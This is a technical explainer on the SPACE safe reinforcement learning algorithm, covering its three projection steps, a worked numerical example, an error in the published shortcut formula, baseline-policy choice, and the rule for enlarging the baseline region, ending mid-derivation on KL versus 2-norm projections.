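Each iteration starts by running the current policy to collect a batch of data. In the racing game, Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 time steps per update, from races of at most 1,000 steps each, and made 600 updates, or six million steps in total. From each batch, SPACE estimates the gradients $g$, $a$ and $c$, the Fisher matrix $F$, and the excesses $d=J_C(\pi_k)-h_C$ and $b=J_D(\pi_k)-h_D$. Each excess is negative when the policy is below the corresponding limit, $h_C$ or $h_D$.

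The environment provides the reward and cost. SPACE computes the divergence by comparing the learner's and the baseline's action probabilities in every visited state. It therefore needs the baseline's action probabilities but not its parameters, so the baseline can have a different architecture from the learner.

The scale of the gradients is easy to get wrong in an implementation. The SPACE paper defines $a$ and $c$ as gradients of an average advantage per step, whereas $b$ and $d$ are totals over an episode. The paper's projection problems convert the average to a total by dividing it by $1-\gamma$, but the experiments use a discount factor of 1 for cost and divergence, which would mean dividing by zero. With undiscounted costs, the correct conversion is to multiply by the episode length. In a 1,000-step race, omitting this factor would make $c$ a thousand times too small and the correction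 for an existing violation a thousand times too long.

The other concerns $a$, which Yang and colleagues define through an advantage function, as they do for cost, with the divergence in each state in place of the cost. A change of policy affects the total divergence by changing which states the learner visits and how much it differs from the baseline in each of them. Taken literally, the definition covers only the first effect. In a single-step task, for example, the divergence is the same whichever action the learner draws, so every advantage is zero and so is $a$, even though moving towards the baseline would reduce the divergence.

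An implementation can capture both effects by giving each action its own penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability for that action to the baseline's. Averaged over the learner's actions in a state, this penalty equals the KL divergence in that state, and the usual gradient estimate then includes the direct effect as well.

### The three steps

The reward step is the same as PCPO's. It leads to the point

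$$\theta_{k+\frac13}=\theta_k+s\,F^{-1}g,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}.$$

The baseline step projects this point onto the linearised baseline region, using the same half-space formula as for cost:

$$\theta_{k+\frac23}=\theta_{k+\frac13}-\lambda_D L^{-1}a,\qquad \lambda_D=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{a^{\top}(\theta_{k+\frac13}-\theta_k)+b}{a^{\top}L^{-1}a}\right).$$

The cost step then projects the result onto the linearised cost limit:

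$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{k+\frac23}-\lambda_C L^{-1}c,\qquad \lambda_C=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{c^{\top}(\theta_{k+\frac23}-\theta_k)+d}{c^{\top}L^{-1}c}\right).$$

As before, $L=F$ gives the KL projection and $L=I$ gives the 2-norm projection. The numbers $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_C$ are the sizes of the two corrections, and either can be zero. SPACE computes all the gradients at the current policy $\pi_k$, as PCPO does. For the KL projection, it also reuses the Fisher matrix from the reward step, which is reasonable as long as the steps are small.

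After the update the algorithm discards the batch. If cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous policy, it also enlarges $h_D$.

### What the baseline step does

The second step minimises the distance from the reward-step policy to the new one. It stops at the edge of the baseline region and has no effect if the reward-step policy is already inside. The project page, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, overstates this step by describing it as a projection that minimises the distance between the current policy and the baseline.

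The main difference from adding an imitation term to the objective is that SPACE pulls the policy toward the baseline only when it is outside the allowed region around the baseline, while an imitation term pulls at every update. The trust region also limits the combined step for reward and imitation, so following the baseline more closely can leave less room to improve reward. In SPACE, the reward step can use the whole trust region, and a separate correction then moves the policy as far as needed to reach the allowed region.

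When $h_D$ is so large that the policy never leaves the region, $\lambda_D$ is always zero and SPACE is identical to PCPO. When $h_D$ is small and the learner starts far from the baseline, $b$ is large and the baseline correction can be much longer than the reward step. The linear estimates are then least reliable, as they are for PCPO's cost correction after a large violation. Yang and colleagues suspect that this kind of inaccurate projection can make the policy zigzag.

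### Why cost comes last

After the baseline step, the predicted divergence is within $h_D$, but the cost projection may raise it above $h_D$ again. Only the constraint handled last is sure to hold at the end of the pass, at least in the linear approximation.

The baseline region is only an aid to learning, so ending a little outside it is better than exceeding the cost limit. The update therefore projects onto the cost constraint last. Even when no policy satisfies both constraints, the update ends at a policy that the linear model predicts to be safe.

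For PCPO, Yang and colleagues suggest alternating projections to reach the overlap of all the constraint sets. SPACE makes only one pass of projections per batch of data, so the policy may still be outside the overlap when the next reward step begins. A single pass is suitable for a constraint used only for guidance.

### A worked example

Take a policy with two parameters and write every position relative to the current policy, which is at $(0,0)$. Let

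$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad g=(2,4),\quad c=(1,1),\quad a=(0,-4),\quad \delta=0.04,\quad d=-0.1,\quad b=0.5.$$

The current policy is 0.1 under the cost limit and 0.5 outside the baseline region. Raising the second parameter moves the policy closer to the baseline and increases reward, but it also increases cost. The baseline in this example is useful but somewhat unsafe. The update uses the KL projection, so $L=F$.

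The **reward step** follows the natural gradient, $F^{-1}g=(2,1)$. Since $g^{\top}F^{-1}g=8$, the scale is $s=\sqrt{0.08/8}=0.1$, and the step ends at $(0.2,\,0.1)$. The predicted cost there exceeds the limit by $0.2+0.1-0.1=0.2$. The predicted divergence exceeds $h_D$ by $-0.4+0.5=0.1$, so the reward step has already covered most of the distance to the baseline region.

In the baseline step, $F^{-1}a=(0,-1)$ and $a^{\top}F^{-1}a=4$, so $\lambda_D=0.1/4=0.025$. The correction raises the second parameter by 0.025, which moves the policy to $(0.2,\,0.125)$, on the edge of the baseline region. The predicted cost rises to 0.225 above the limit.

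The **cost step** uses $F^{-1}c=(1,\,0.25)$ and $c^{\top}F^{-1}c=1.25$, so the correction has size $\lambda_C=0.225/1.25=0.18$. Subtracting $(0.18,\,0.045)$ gives the final parameters $(0.02,\,0.08)$, which sum to the cost limit of 0.1.

The cost step has lowered the second parameter from 0.125 to 0.08, so the predicted divergence is above $h_D$ again, by 0.18. This is more than the 0.1 before the baseline step, but the cost step would have raised the divergence in any case. Without the baseline step, the update would be PCPO's, ending at $(0.04,\,0.06)$ with a divergence 0.26 above $h_D$. The baseline step lowered the predicted divergence by 0.1, and 0.08 of that reduction remains because the cost step has undone only a fifth of the move towards the baseline.

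In general, when both corrections are active, the fraction undone is

$$\frac{(c^{\top}L^{-1}a)^2}{(a^{\top}L^{-1}a)\,(c^{\top}L^{-1}c)},$$

or the squared cosine of the angle between the two corrections. At right angles they do not interfere. If they point in exactly opposite directions, the cost step cancels the whole baseline step.

The table gives the linear predictions at each point and the results of some other ways to combine the corrections. The last row is the result of repeating the two projections until both constraints hold.

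| Point | Position | Cost minus limit | Divergence minus $h_D$ | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the reward step | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After the baseline step | (0.2, 0.125) | 0.225 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After the cost step | (0.02, 0.08) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| PCPO, no baseline step | (0.04, 0.06) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Cost step before baseline step | (0.04, 0.125) | 0.065 | 0 | 0.58 |
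| Repeated projections | (−0.025, 0.125) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Reversing the order gives a higher predicted reward, but only by exceeding the limit. Each extra round of projections cuts the remaining divergence by a factor of five, from 0.18 to 0.036 and then 0.0072. Repeating the projections gives more reward than a single pass because this baseline policy happens to be a useful guide. With a bad baseline, repeating them to reach the baseline region could reduce the reward.

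### The shortcut in the published formula

The main text of the SPACE paper defines the cost step as a projection of $\theta_{k+\frac23}$, the point after the baseline step. An appendix derives the closed form differently. There Yang and colleagues project $\theta_{k+\frac13}$, the point after the reward step, and explain that this keeps the computation cheap. They then add the two corrections together:

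$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+s\,F^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\frac{s\,a^{\top}F^{-1}g+b}{a^{\top}L^{-1}a}\right)L^{-1}a-\max\!\left(0,\frac{s\,c^{\top}F^{-1}g+d}{c^{\top}L^{-1}c}\right)L^{-1}c.$$

SPACE's pseudocode uses this update. The update's second correction is the one PCPO would make without a baseline, so it does not account for any cost that the baseline step adds.

The paper does not work out the consequence, but it takes only a line of algebra. Suppose that both corrections are active. Multiply the whole update by $c^{\top}$ and add $d$ to get the predicted cost relative to the limit:

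$$c^{\top}(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)+d=\big(s\,c^{\top}F^{-1}g+d\big)-\lambda_D\,c^{\top}L^{-1}a-\big(s\,c^{\top}F^{-1}g+d\big)=-\lambda_D\,c^{\top}L^{-1}a.$$

The cost correction cancels the excess left by the reward step but not the change in cost from the baseline step. If moving towards the baseline raises cost, the update ends over the limit by exactly that increase, whereas true sequential projection would end on the limit.

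In the example, both corrections start from $(0.2,\,0.1)$. The baseline correction is $(0,\,0.025)$ as before. The cost correction now removes an excess of 0.2 instead of 0.225, so it has size 0.16 and subtracts $(0.16,\,0.04)$. The shortcut ends at $(0.04,\,0.085)$, where the predicted cost is 0.025 over the limit. The formula gives the same excess, since $c^{\top}F^{-1}a=-1$ and $\lambda_D=0.025$.

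When moving towards the baseline lowers cost, the shortcut instead corrects too much. With $a=(0,4)$ and $b=-0.3$ in the example, the baseline now lies in the direction of a smaller second parameter. True sequential projection ends on the limit with a predicted reward gain of 0.28, while the shortcut ends 0.025 under the limit with a gain of 0.22. This error is on the safe side but loses some reward.

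The shortcut can also miss a violation altogether. If the cost limit in the original example is relaxed so that $d=-0.31$, the reward step ends 0.01 under the limit, and the shortcut makes no cost correction. But the baseline step adds 0.025 to the predicted cost, which puts the policy 0.015 over the limit. In every case, the predicted violation is at most the cost added by the baseline step.

The sign of the error depends on $c^{\top}L^{-1}a$ at the current policy, not on whether the teacher is safe overall. For example, if braking adds to the cost, a car that hardly moves has a low cost, and following even a careful driver would raise it at first. However, a learner that brakes constantly could lower its cost by moving towards a teacher who brakes too often but less than it does.

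### How large the error can become

The shortcut keeps the update within the trust region if the current policy already satisfies both constraints and the projection is the KL projection. Its end point is halfway between two reflections of the reward-step point, one across the boundary of each violated constraint. In the example, the reflections are $(0.2,\,0.15)$ and $(-0.12,\,0.02)$, and their midpoint is $(0.04,\,0.085)$. Each reflection moves only points that violate its constraint and, like a projection, never increases the distance between two points. Neither reflection moves the current policy, so the shortcut's end point is no further from it than the reward-step point is.

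PCPO's bound on cost therefore carries over with one extra term, the cost that the baseline step adds. For a policy that starts inside both constraints, this term is at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,c^{\top}F^{-1}c}$, the largest change in predicted cost available within the trust region, so a small $\delta$ keeps it small. This limit does not apply to a policy that starts well outside the baseline region, because $\lambda_D$ grows with $b$ whatever the value of $\delta$. The term can thus be largest early in training, when the policy may still be far from the baseline.

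One such violation matters little if the next update removes it, as it does in the example if the gradients stay the same. The next reward step alone then carries the policy into the baseline region, so the baseline correction is zero and the update ends exactly on the cost limit. The errors also don't accumulate, because each update recalculates the current excess $d$ and corrects for it.

However, the violation can persist when increasing reward at constant cost moves the policy away from the teacher. If $g$ in the example is $(2,1)$ instead, reward along the cost limit increases as the second parameter falls, but the baseline correction keeps raising that parameter. With the gradients and $h_D$ held fixed, repeated shortcut updates settle at a policy whose cost is 0.034 over the limit, while true sequential projections settle on the limit. The linear approximation has no error once the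 policy stops moving, so the real cost is over the limit by the same amount.

This situation is realistic because the learner should eventually move away from a sub-optimal teacher. Two features of SPACE limit the error. The lasting excess is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so it would shrink from 0.034 to 0.0017 with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the value SPACE uses in most tasks. Enlarging $h_D$ can also put the policy inside the baseline region, which switches off the baseline correction and removes the error it causes. Yang and colleagues report that SPACE met the cost limit in all their tasks, which suggests that any remaining error was too small to show. A task with a larger trust region or a fixed baseline region would have less margin.

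### Removing the shortcut

The saving in computation is very small. To project from the correct point, an implementation needs only one more term in the numerator of the cost correction:

$$\lambda_C=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s\,c^{\top}F^{-1}g+d-\lambda_D\,c^{\top}L^{-1}a}{c^{\top}L^{-1}c}\right).$$

The vector $L^{-1}a$ is already available from the baseline step, so the new term takes a single dot product. For the point robot in the circle task, whose network has roughly 2,800 parameters, that is about 2,800 multiplications. SPACE already estimates $F^{-1}a$ by conjugate gradients, which takes many products with a Fisher matrix computed from a batch of 50,000 time steps in this task and 100,000 in the two ant tasks.

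The running times also support this. Yang and colleagues timed SPACE and PCPO on the same machine for each task. In the racing game, one update took 972 seconds with SPACE and 994 with PCPO, so the 600 updates of a single SPACE run would take almost a week. SPACE was slower in the point-circle task, at 51 seconds against 35, but it was faster than PCPO in five of the seven settings despite doing an extra projection. The differences must come mainly from something other than the projection formula, such as the time spent running the simulator, and one more dot product would not be noticeable.

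There is little reason to keep the shortcut in a new implementation. The extra term keeps each update at or below the linearised cost limit, whichever direction the baseline moves the policy. The linear approximation still introduces error, and the estimates of $c$ and $d$ are still noisy.

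## Choosing a baseline policy and how closely to follow it

SPACE's update depends on the baseline policy $\pi_B$ and on the size $h_D$ of the region around it. In two of the test tasks, very different baselines led to the same final reward, because $h_D$ grew during training and let the learner move away from the baseline. The SPACE paper uses a lemma to support its rule for enlarging $h_D$, but the proof does not show that the region becomes large enough.

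### The baselines in the experiments

Yang and colleagues used four kinds of baseline:

- **Low-cost:** cost near zero but poor reward, like the school-bus driver.
- **High-reward:** better reward but a cost above the limit, like the racing driver.
- **Near-limit:** cost close to $h_C$, with no guarantee of a good reward.
- **Human:** a policy fitted to 20 minutes of a person's play in the racing game.

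The low-cost and high-reward baselines were compared on the gather and circle tasks. Both traffic tasks used a near-limit baseline, which is also low-cost because the cost limit in those tasks is zero.

All the baselines except the human one were trained with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. When the learner's task differed from the baseline's, only the cost limit changed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about baselines from a different robot or road network. Yang and colleagues also leave rule-based controllers to future work. They suggest using whichever baseline is closest to the current policy when several are available, but they did not test this.

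### Fitting a policy to a human driver

The player controlled the car with four arrow keys while the researchers recorded the screen, the actions and the rewards. They then trained the baseline on this recording with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). DDPG trains a critic network, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and an actor network, which learns to choose actions with high estimates. DDPG can learn from actions that another policy chose, which makes it "a natural fit for using demonstrations", according to *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017).

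So DDPG looks for actions that the critic rates above the driver's instead of simply copying the driver, but it cannot try them out when it has only a recording to learn from. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained DDPG on a million recorded steps from an expert policy for a simulated hopping robot. The critic overrated actions that the expert had not taken, the actor chose them, and the agent failed to learn. In ordinary training, the agent would have tried those actions, received less reward than the critic predicted, and corrected the estimates.

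The racing baseline's reward of about 5 may therefore be due as much to the fitting method as to the driver. The experiment is a good test of learning from a very poor baseline, but it does not show how much a better copy of the same driver would have helped.

A policy fitted to a human's recorded play can sometimes do better than the human without interacting with the game, although Yang and colleagues reason that it cannot. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions, a form of Q-learning restricted to recorded actions matches or outperforms the policy that produced them. With plain DDPG, the greater risk is that the fitted policy will be much worse than the human.

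The usual alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It avoids the critic's errors but can give the baseline the wrong action probabilities, which matters for SPACE.

### The probabilities a baseline must supply

$J_D$ sums $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_B(s))$ over every state the learner visits, so the baseline $\pi_B$ must assign nonzero probability to every action the learner might take, even in states far from any demonstration. Otherwise, the divergence is infinite and SPACE cannot compute a baseline correction.

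A conventional controller that always picks one action per state has this problem in every state, because any departure from it has infinite KL divergence. In *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019) studied a student policy that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of its teacher. For deterministic teachers, they suggest adding a little noise to the teacher's actions, although this loses some information.

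They also considered the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_B\,\|\,\pi)$, and used it in most of their experiments. It lets the student take actions the teacher never takes, but requires the student to keep some probability on every action the teacher does take. This works poorly with an unsafe teacher because the student could never completely rule out the teacher's dangerous actions.

Nazari and colleagues tried a bounded measure, the Hellinger distance, but the student's policy stayed highly random and did not improve. They had more success when they clipped the divergence, which let the student disagree completely with the teacher in a chosen percentage of states. In SPACE, similar clipping would stop a few states from using up all of $h_D$.

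Behavioural cloning can accidentally assign zero probability to an action. With finitely many states and actions, it sets each action's probability in a state to its share of the choices recorded there, so an action that was never recorded gets probability zero. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that a policy fitted this way can miss actions the demonstrator would sometimes take, and that later reinforcement learning may then be unable to match the demonstrator. They propose fitting the posterior distribution instead, which accounts for uncertainty about the demonstrator's behaviour given the data.

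Suppose a driver passes a bend ten times without braking. Behavioural cloning estimates the probability of braking there as zero. If every braking probability was equally likely beforehand, the posterior average is $1/12$. For a learner that brakes there half the time, the divergence from the cloned baseline is infinite, while the divergence from the posterior average is about 0.59. After a thousand passes without braking, the posterior average falls to $1/1002$ and the divergence from it rises to about 2.8, so this baseline constrains the learner more tightly when there is more evidence of how the driver behaves.

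Wagenmaker and colleagues found that starting from posterior policies made later reinforcement learning more effective, both in simulation and on real robots, without making the initial policy worse. They used these policies as starting points, not as the reference in a KL constraint. They also used diffusion models, whose action probabilities take a lot of computation, so the idea would be easier to use in SPACE with a simpler type of policy.

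### Baselines that are too certain

For continuous actions, a network commonly outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution. With one action dimension, means $\mu$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_B$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B)=\log\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_B^2}-\frac12.$$

This divergence is always finite, but it can be very large. If the learner's standard deviation is 0.1 and its mean is 0.1 away from the baseline's, the divergence is 0.5 when the baseline's standard deviation is also 0.1, and about 97 when it is 0.01. Even with equal means, the narrower baseline gives a divergence of about 47, because the learner's actions vary more than the baseline's. A narrow baseline therefore discourages exploration. Yang and colleagues argue that SPACE keeps the policy random enough to explore,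 but this depends on the baseline's standard deviation.

DDPG learns one action per state, so someone has to choose this standard deviation separately, and the choice affects how strict a given $h_D$ is. When the divergence comes mainly from the gap between the means, halving $\sigma_B$ roughly quadruples the divergence.

Fitting the standard deviation to demonstrations causes a different problem. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural-network baselines had a small variance near the demonstrations and an even smaller one elsewhere, so their predictions were most confident in the states with the least evidence. In one experiment, they fixed the baseline's mean, which alone earned 60% of the best reward, and tried variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the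 gradients grew sharply, and training became unstable or slow.

Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues compared baselines with the same mean but different variances. With variances from neural networks, which had a minimum of about 0.01, the learner succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data, it succeeded almost every time. In a running task, the Gaussian process increased the time per training epoch from about 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points, and to 47 with 15,000. Rudner and colleagues call for better models for image inputs, which the racing game uses.

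The learners that Rudner and colleagues studied had a KL penalty in the objective. SPACE instead uses a projection that divides by the gradient's squared size, so a huge gradient does not by itself cause a huge step. If only the means differ and $h_D$ is close to zero, the divergence is proportional to the square of the gap between the means, so its linear approximation reaches zero halfway to the baseline's mean. One baseline correction then closes about half the gap, regardless of how narrow the baseline is or how small the trust region is. When many states contribute, those where the baseline is narrowest dominate the direction of the correction. With the networks in Rudner and colleagues' study, these would often be states far from the demonstrations.

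### Which baseline helped when

In the gather and circle tasks, SPACE met the cost limit with both the low-cost and the high-reward baseline. Reward rose faster with the high-reward baseline at first and with the low-cost baseline later. Yang and colleagues explain that the low-cost baseline is well inside the cost limit, so the learner can safely use it. A learner that follows the high-reward baseline may go over the limit, and the cost projection then undoes part of the move.

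The learner's initial policy also mattered. In the two point-agent tasks, the untrained policy exceeded the cost limit. The low-cost baseline quickly brought it under the limit without large cost corrections, most clearly in point-circle. In the two ant tasks, the untrained policy was already within the limit. The high-reward baseline sped up learning in ant-gather at around update 200 of 1,500, but both baselines led to the same final reward in both ant tasks. By then $h_D$ had grown, and most of the improvement came from the reward step.

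This suggests using a low-cost baseline when the untrained policy exceeds the cost limit, and a high-reward baseline when the untrained policy is within the limit and early reward matters. The evidence comes from only four tasks with five runs each. The baselines also differed in both reward and cost, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

A baseline that breaks the limit can still help the learner satisfy it. In the grid task the baseline was slightly unsafe, but staying close to it helped SPACE meet the limit sooner. In both traffic tasks the divergence between the learner and the baseline fell throughout training. In the racing game it fell at first and then rose, as one would expect if the baseline were useful only early in training.

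### How tight the starting region is

The paper lists starting values of $h_D$ between 3 and 10. Because $h_D$ limits the total divergence over an episode, the same value is much stricter in a long episode than in a short one. The table shows each starting value divided by the episode length. The last column gives the corresponding gap between the two policies' mean actions, in standard deviations, assuming both policies have the same spread.

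| Task | Starting $h_D$ | Steps per episode | Divergence per step | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-gather | 3 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Point-circle | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Grid | 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| Bottleneck | 10 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ant-circle | 5 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ant-gather | 3 | 500 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| Racing | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

In the racing game, the learner's mean action can differ from the baseline's by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The learner must therefore almost copy a baseline that earns very little reward, so the region has to grow before the learner can drive well. For a new task, choosing a divergence per step and multiplying it by the episode length makes more sense than reusing $h_D$ from another task.

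### The rule for enlarging the region

When cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous policy, SPACE enlarges $h_D$ by ten times the squared distance from the cost limit:

$$h_D\leftarrow h_D+10\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-h_C\big)^2\quad\text{if}\quad J_C(\pi_k)>J_C(\pi_{k-1})\ \text{ or }\ J_R(\pi_k)<J_R(\pi_{k-1}).$$

If the cost rises, the baseline region may contain no safe policy, and if the reward falls, the learner may need more freedom to explore. If neither happens, $h_D$ stays the same, no matter how far the policy is over the cost limit.

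Suppose that $h_C=5$, $h_D=5$ and one of the two conditions holds. The new value of $h_D$ then depends only on the cost:

| Cost $J_C$ | Distance from the limit | New $h_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 over | 95 |
| 5.1 | 0.1 over | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 under | 95 |

The rule treats a policy that is three brakes under the limit the same as one that is three brakes over. Yang and colleagues designed it this way so that the region can reach the policies that use their whole cost allowance, even when the baseline is very cautious.

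The weak point is at the limit, where the increment is zero however much the reward falls, even though a policy that has settled there may need more freedom to improve its reward. In the traffic tasks, where the limit is zero, this happens as soon as the policy becomes safe.

In practice, noise keeps the region growing. Suppose training has levelled off with the true cost at the limit, and each batch's cost estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors in cost and reward are independent, at least one of the two conditions holds in about three out of four updates, and each of these updates adds 2.5 to $h_D$ on average. Over 600 updates, noise alone adds about 1,100. The region therefore grows faster when the estimates are noisier, regardless of the quality of the baseline.

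The increment also depends on the units of cost. Counting each brake as 10 instead of 1 would make every increment 100 times larger. A policy at twice the limit adds 0.4 to $h_D$ in ant-gather, where the limit is 0.2, and 250 in point-circle, where the limit is 5. Yang and colleagues report that the constant of 10 has little effect on performance because later updates adjust $h_D$, but those updates can only correct a constant that is too small.

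Because $h_D$ never shrinks, one bad batch can permanently remove the baseline's influence. If cost rises to an average of 30 brakes in the racing game, $h_D$ increases by 6,250, or more than six units of divergence per step. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent's performance with that of an agent learning from reward alone, and raises the weight on the teacher when its supervision helps and lowers it when it does not. SPACE makes no such comparison, so $h_D$ may grow even when the baseline is still useful.

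### What Lemma 4.1 proves

The squared term in the rule comes from Lemma 4.1 of the SPACE paper. It states that if $h_D$ grows by at least an amount of order $(J_C(\pi_k)-h_C)^2$, the new region contains a policy that meets the cost limit, and the region also reaches the boundary where cost equals the limit.

The proof considers a policy $\pi'$ on that boundary and estimates its distance from the baseline. It first rearranges the inequality behind CPO's cost bound to get a minimum distance between $\pi'$ and the current policy:

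$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_k)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\gamma)^4\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-h_C\big)^2}{2\gamma^2\epsilon_C^2}.$$

An identity for KL divergence then relates this to the baseline:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_B)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_B)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_k)-\sum_a\big(\pi'(a)-\pi_k(a)\big)\log\frac{\pi_B(a)}{\pi_k(a)}.$$

The proof treats the left-hand side, averaged over states, as the new $h_D$ and the first term on the right as the old $h_D$. It concludes that the difference between the two is of the order of the squared excess.

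The main problem is that this is a lower bound on the distance to $\pi'$. The region must be at least that large, but a region of that size may still be too small. A guarantee would require an upper bound on the distance.

The lemma fails in a small example. An agent in a single state repeatedly decides whether to brake, and each brake costs 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, every discounted total is ten times its value per step. The cost limit is 1, so a safe policy brakes at most 10% of the time. The baseline brakes 50% of the time, and $h_D=1$. If the learner brakes 10% of the time, its excess cost is zero, so the lemma does not require enlarging the region. But the learner's divergence from the baseline is 3.68, well above $h_D$, and policies that brake less are further away. The region therefore contains no safe policy, although the lemma implies that it does. The proof does not cover this case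 because it assumes that the current policy is on the edge of the region. SPACE often ends an update outside the region because the cost projection comes last.

The result can fail even when the current policy is on the edge. Suppose the learner brakes 10.1% of the time, so its cost is 1.01. To reach the nearest safe policy, $h_D$ must grow by about 0.022, but the rule adds only 0.001. The rule adds too little because, for small policy changes, the last term of the identity is proportional to the change itself and can be much larger than the squared excess.

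Even the lower bound is unreliable. Its proof drops the predicted change in cost. This step is valid only if the change is not negative, but moving from an over-limit policy to the limit normally lowers the predicted cost. In the braking example, the formula gives a minimum divergence of 0.0062 for a change from 10.1% to 10%, but the actual divergence is about 0.000006.

The numbers in the lemma are also very different from those in the experiments. At $\gamma=0.995$, the lemma multiplies the squared excess by about $3\times10^{-10}/\epsilon_C^2$, while SPACE multiplies it by 10. The two factors would agree only if $\epsilon_C$ were about $5.6\times10^{-6}$. Since two policies' costs can differ by at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$, the increment in the proof cannot exceed $(1-\gamma)^2/(2\gamma^2)$, or about 0.000013, whereas SPACE's rule adds 90 for an excess of 3. The experiments use a cost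 discount of 1, which makes the lemma's factor zero.

So only experiments can justify the rule. A simpler way to guarantee an overlap is to raise $h_D$ to at least $J_D(\pi_k)$ whenever the current policy meets the cost limit. The region then contains at least one safe policy, the current one. The drawback is that SPACE would then pull a safe policy back towards the baseline only if the next reward step moved it further away.

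Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the region may never grow enough to contain the best policy. They suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new baseline. Their evidence is the bottleneck task, where SPACE improved on a baseline policy that PCPO had learned. This supports repeated runs but doesn't show that they are better than one longer run, because SPACE benefited from PCPO's training as well as its own.

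### Fixed and adaptive regions

To test the rule, Yang and colleagues compared it with a fixed $h_D$. In ant-circle, the adaptive region led to 2.3 times as much reward. Reward rose as the learner moved away from the baseline, which suggests that the baseline was a poor guide. In point-gather, the adaptive region made no difference to reward. The divergence fell throughout training, so the learner had little need for a larger region.

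Episode length may explain part of this contrast. If the fixed runs used the starting values in the table above, the learner in point-gather could diverge 20 times as much per step as the one in ant-circle. A larger fixed region might have done well in ant-circle too. The experiment shows that a region can be too small, but not that this rule is the best way to enlarge it.

The researchers also tried starting values of 1, 5 and 25 in ant-circle and the racing game. Average reward, average cost and the divergence throughout training were similar for all three, probably because the increments are large compared with the starting values. A single increment of 90 raises 1 to 91 and 25 to 115, so the original difference soon matters little.

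The starting value affected reliability. In the racing game, the standard deviation of reward was six times larger with a starting value of 1 than with 25. Yang and colleagues suspect this was due to zigzagging, which inaccurate projections can cause. Since the smaller region did not raise average reward, 25 is the better of the two starting values for that task.

### Signs that the region is too small or too large

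Logging $J_D$, $h_D$ and the size of the baseline correction $\lambda_D$ during training reveals most problems with the region. The region is probably too small if $\lambda_D$ is positive in nearly every update and reward has levelled off near the baseline's own reward. Large differences between random seeds, as in the racing game, also suggest that the region is too small.

If $J_D$ stays above $h_D$ even though the baseline correction is always active, the cost step may be moving the policy out of the region $h_D$ allows every time. That region may then contain no safe policy. If cost has also settled at its limit, the rule barely raises $h_D$, so someone has to raise it by hand or start again with a different baseline. With the published shortcut formula, a constant baseline correction can also keep the cost slightly over the limit.

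If $J_D$ is well below $h_D$ and $\lambda_D$ is zero in every update, the region has grown too large to affect the updates, and SPACE is the same as PCPO. This is often desirable late in training. If it happens within the first few updates, the baseline has had almost no influence, and the likely cause is a large increment from an early batch whose cost was far from the limit. A smaller constant or a cap on each increment would let the baseline influence the policy for longer.

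## Choosing between the KL and the 2-norm projection

PCPO and SPACE both let the user choose the matrix $L$, which defines distance in the projections. If the gradients and the Fisher matrix $F$ were exact, the KL projection ($L=F$) would be the better choice, because its updates converge to a point on the cost limit only if the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum hold there. Updates with the 2-norm projection ($L=I$) can also converge to points where those conditions don't hold. But $F$ is estimated and hard to invert, and the 2-norm projection satisfied the cost limit better in the two traffic tasks.

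### What each distance measures

Both projections give a policy that satisfies the linearised constraint. The KL projection gives the one whose behaviour is closest to the starting policy's, as measured by the quadratic approximation to KL divergence, while the 2-norm projection gives the one whose parameters are closest. The 2-norm weights all parameters equally, even if one hardly affects the car's actions and another turns the wheel sharply.

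Only the KL projection is unaffected by how the programmer parameterises the network. Suppose new parameters $\phi$ describe the same network, with $\theta=M\phi$ for some invertible matrix $M$. By the chain rule, the cost gradient becomes $M^{\top}c$ and the Fisher matrix becomes $M^{\top}FM$. The KL correction then has the direction

$$(M^{\top}FM)^{-1}M^{\top}c=M^{-1}F^{-1}c.$$

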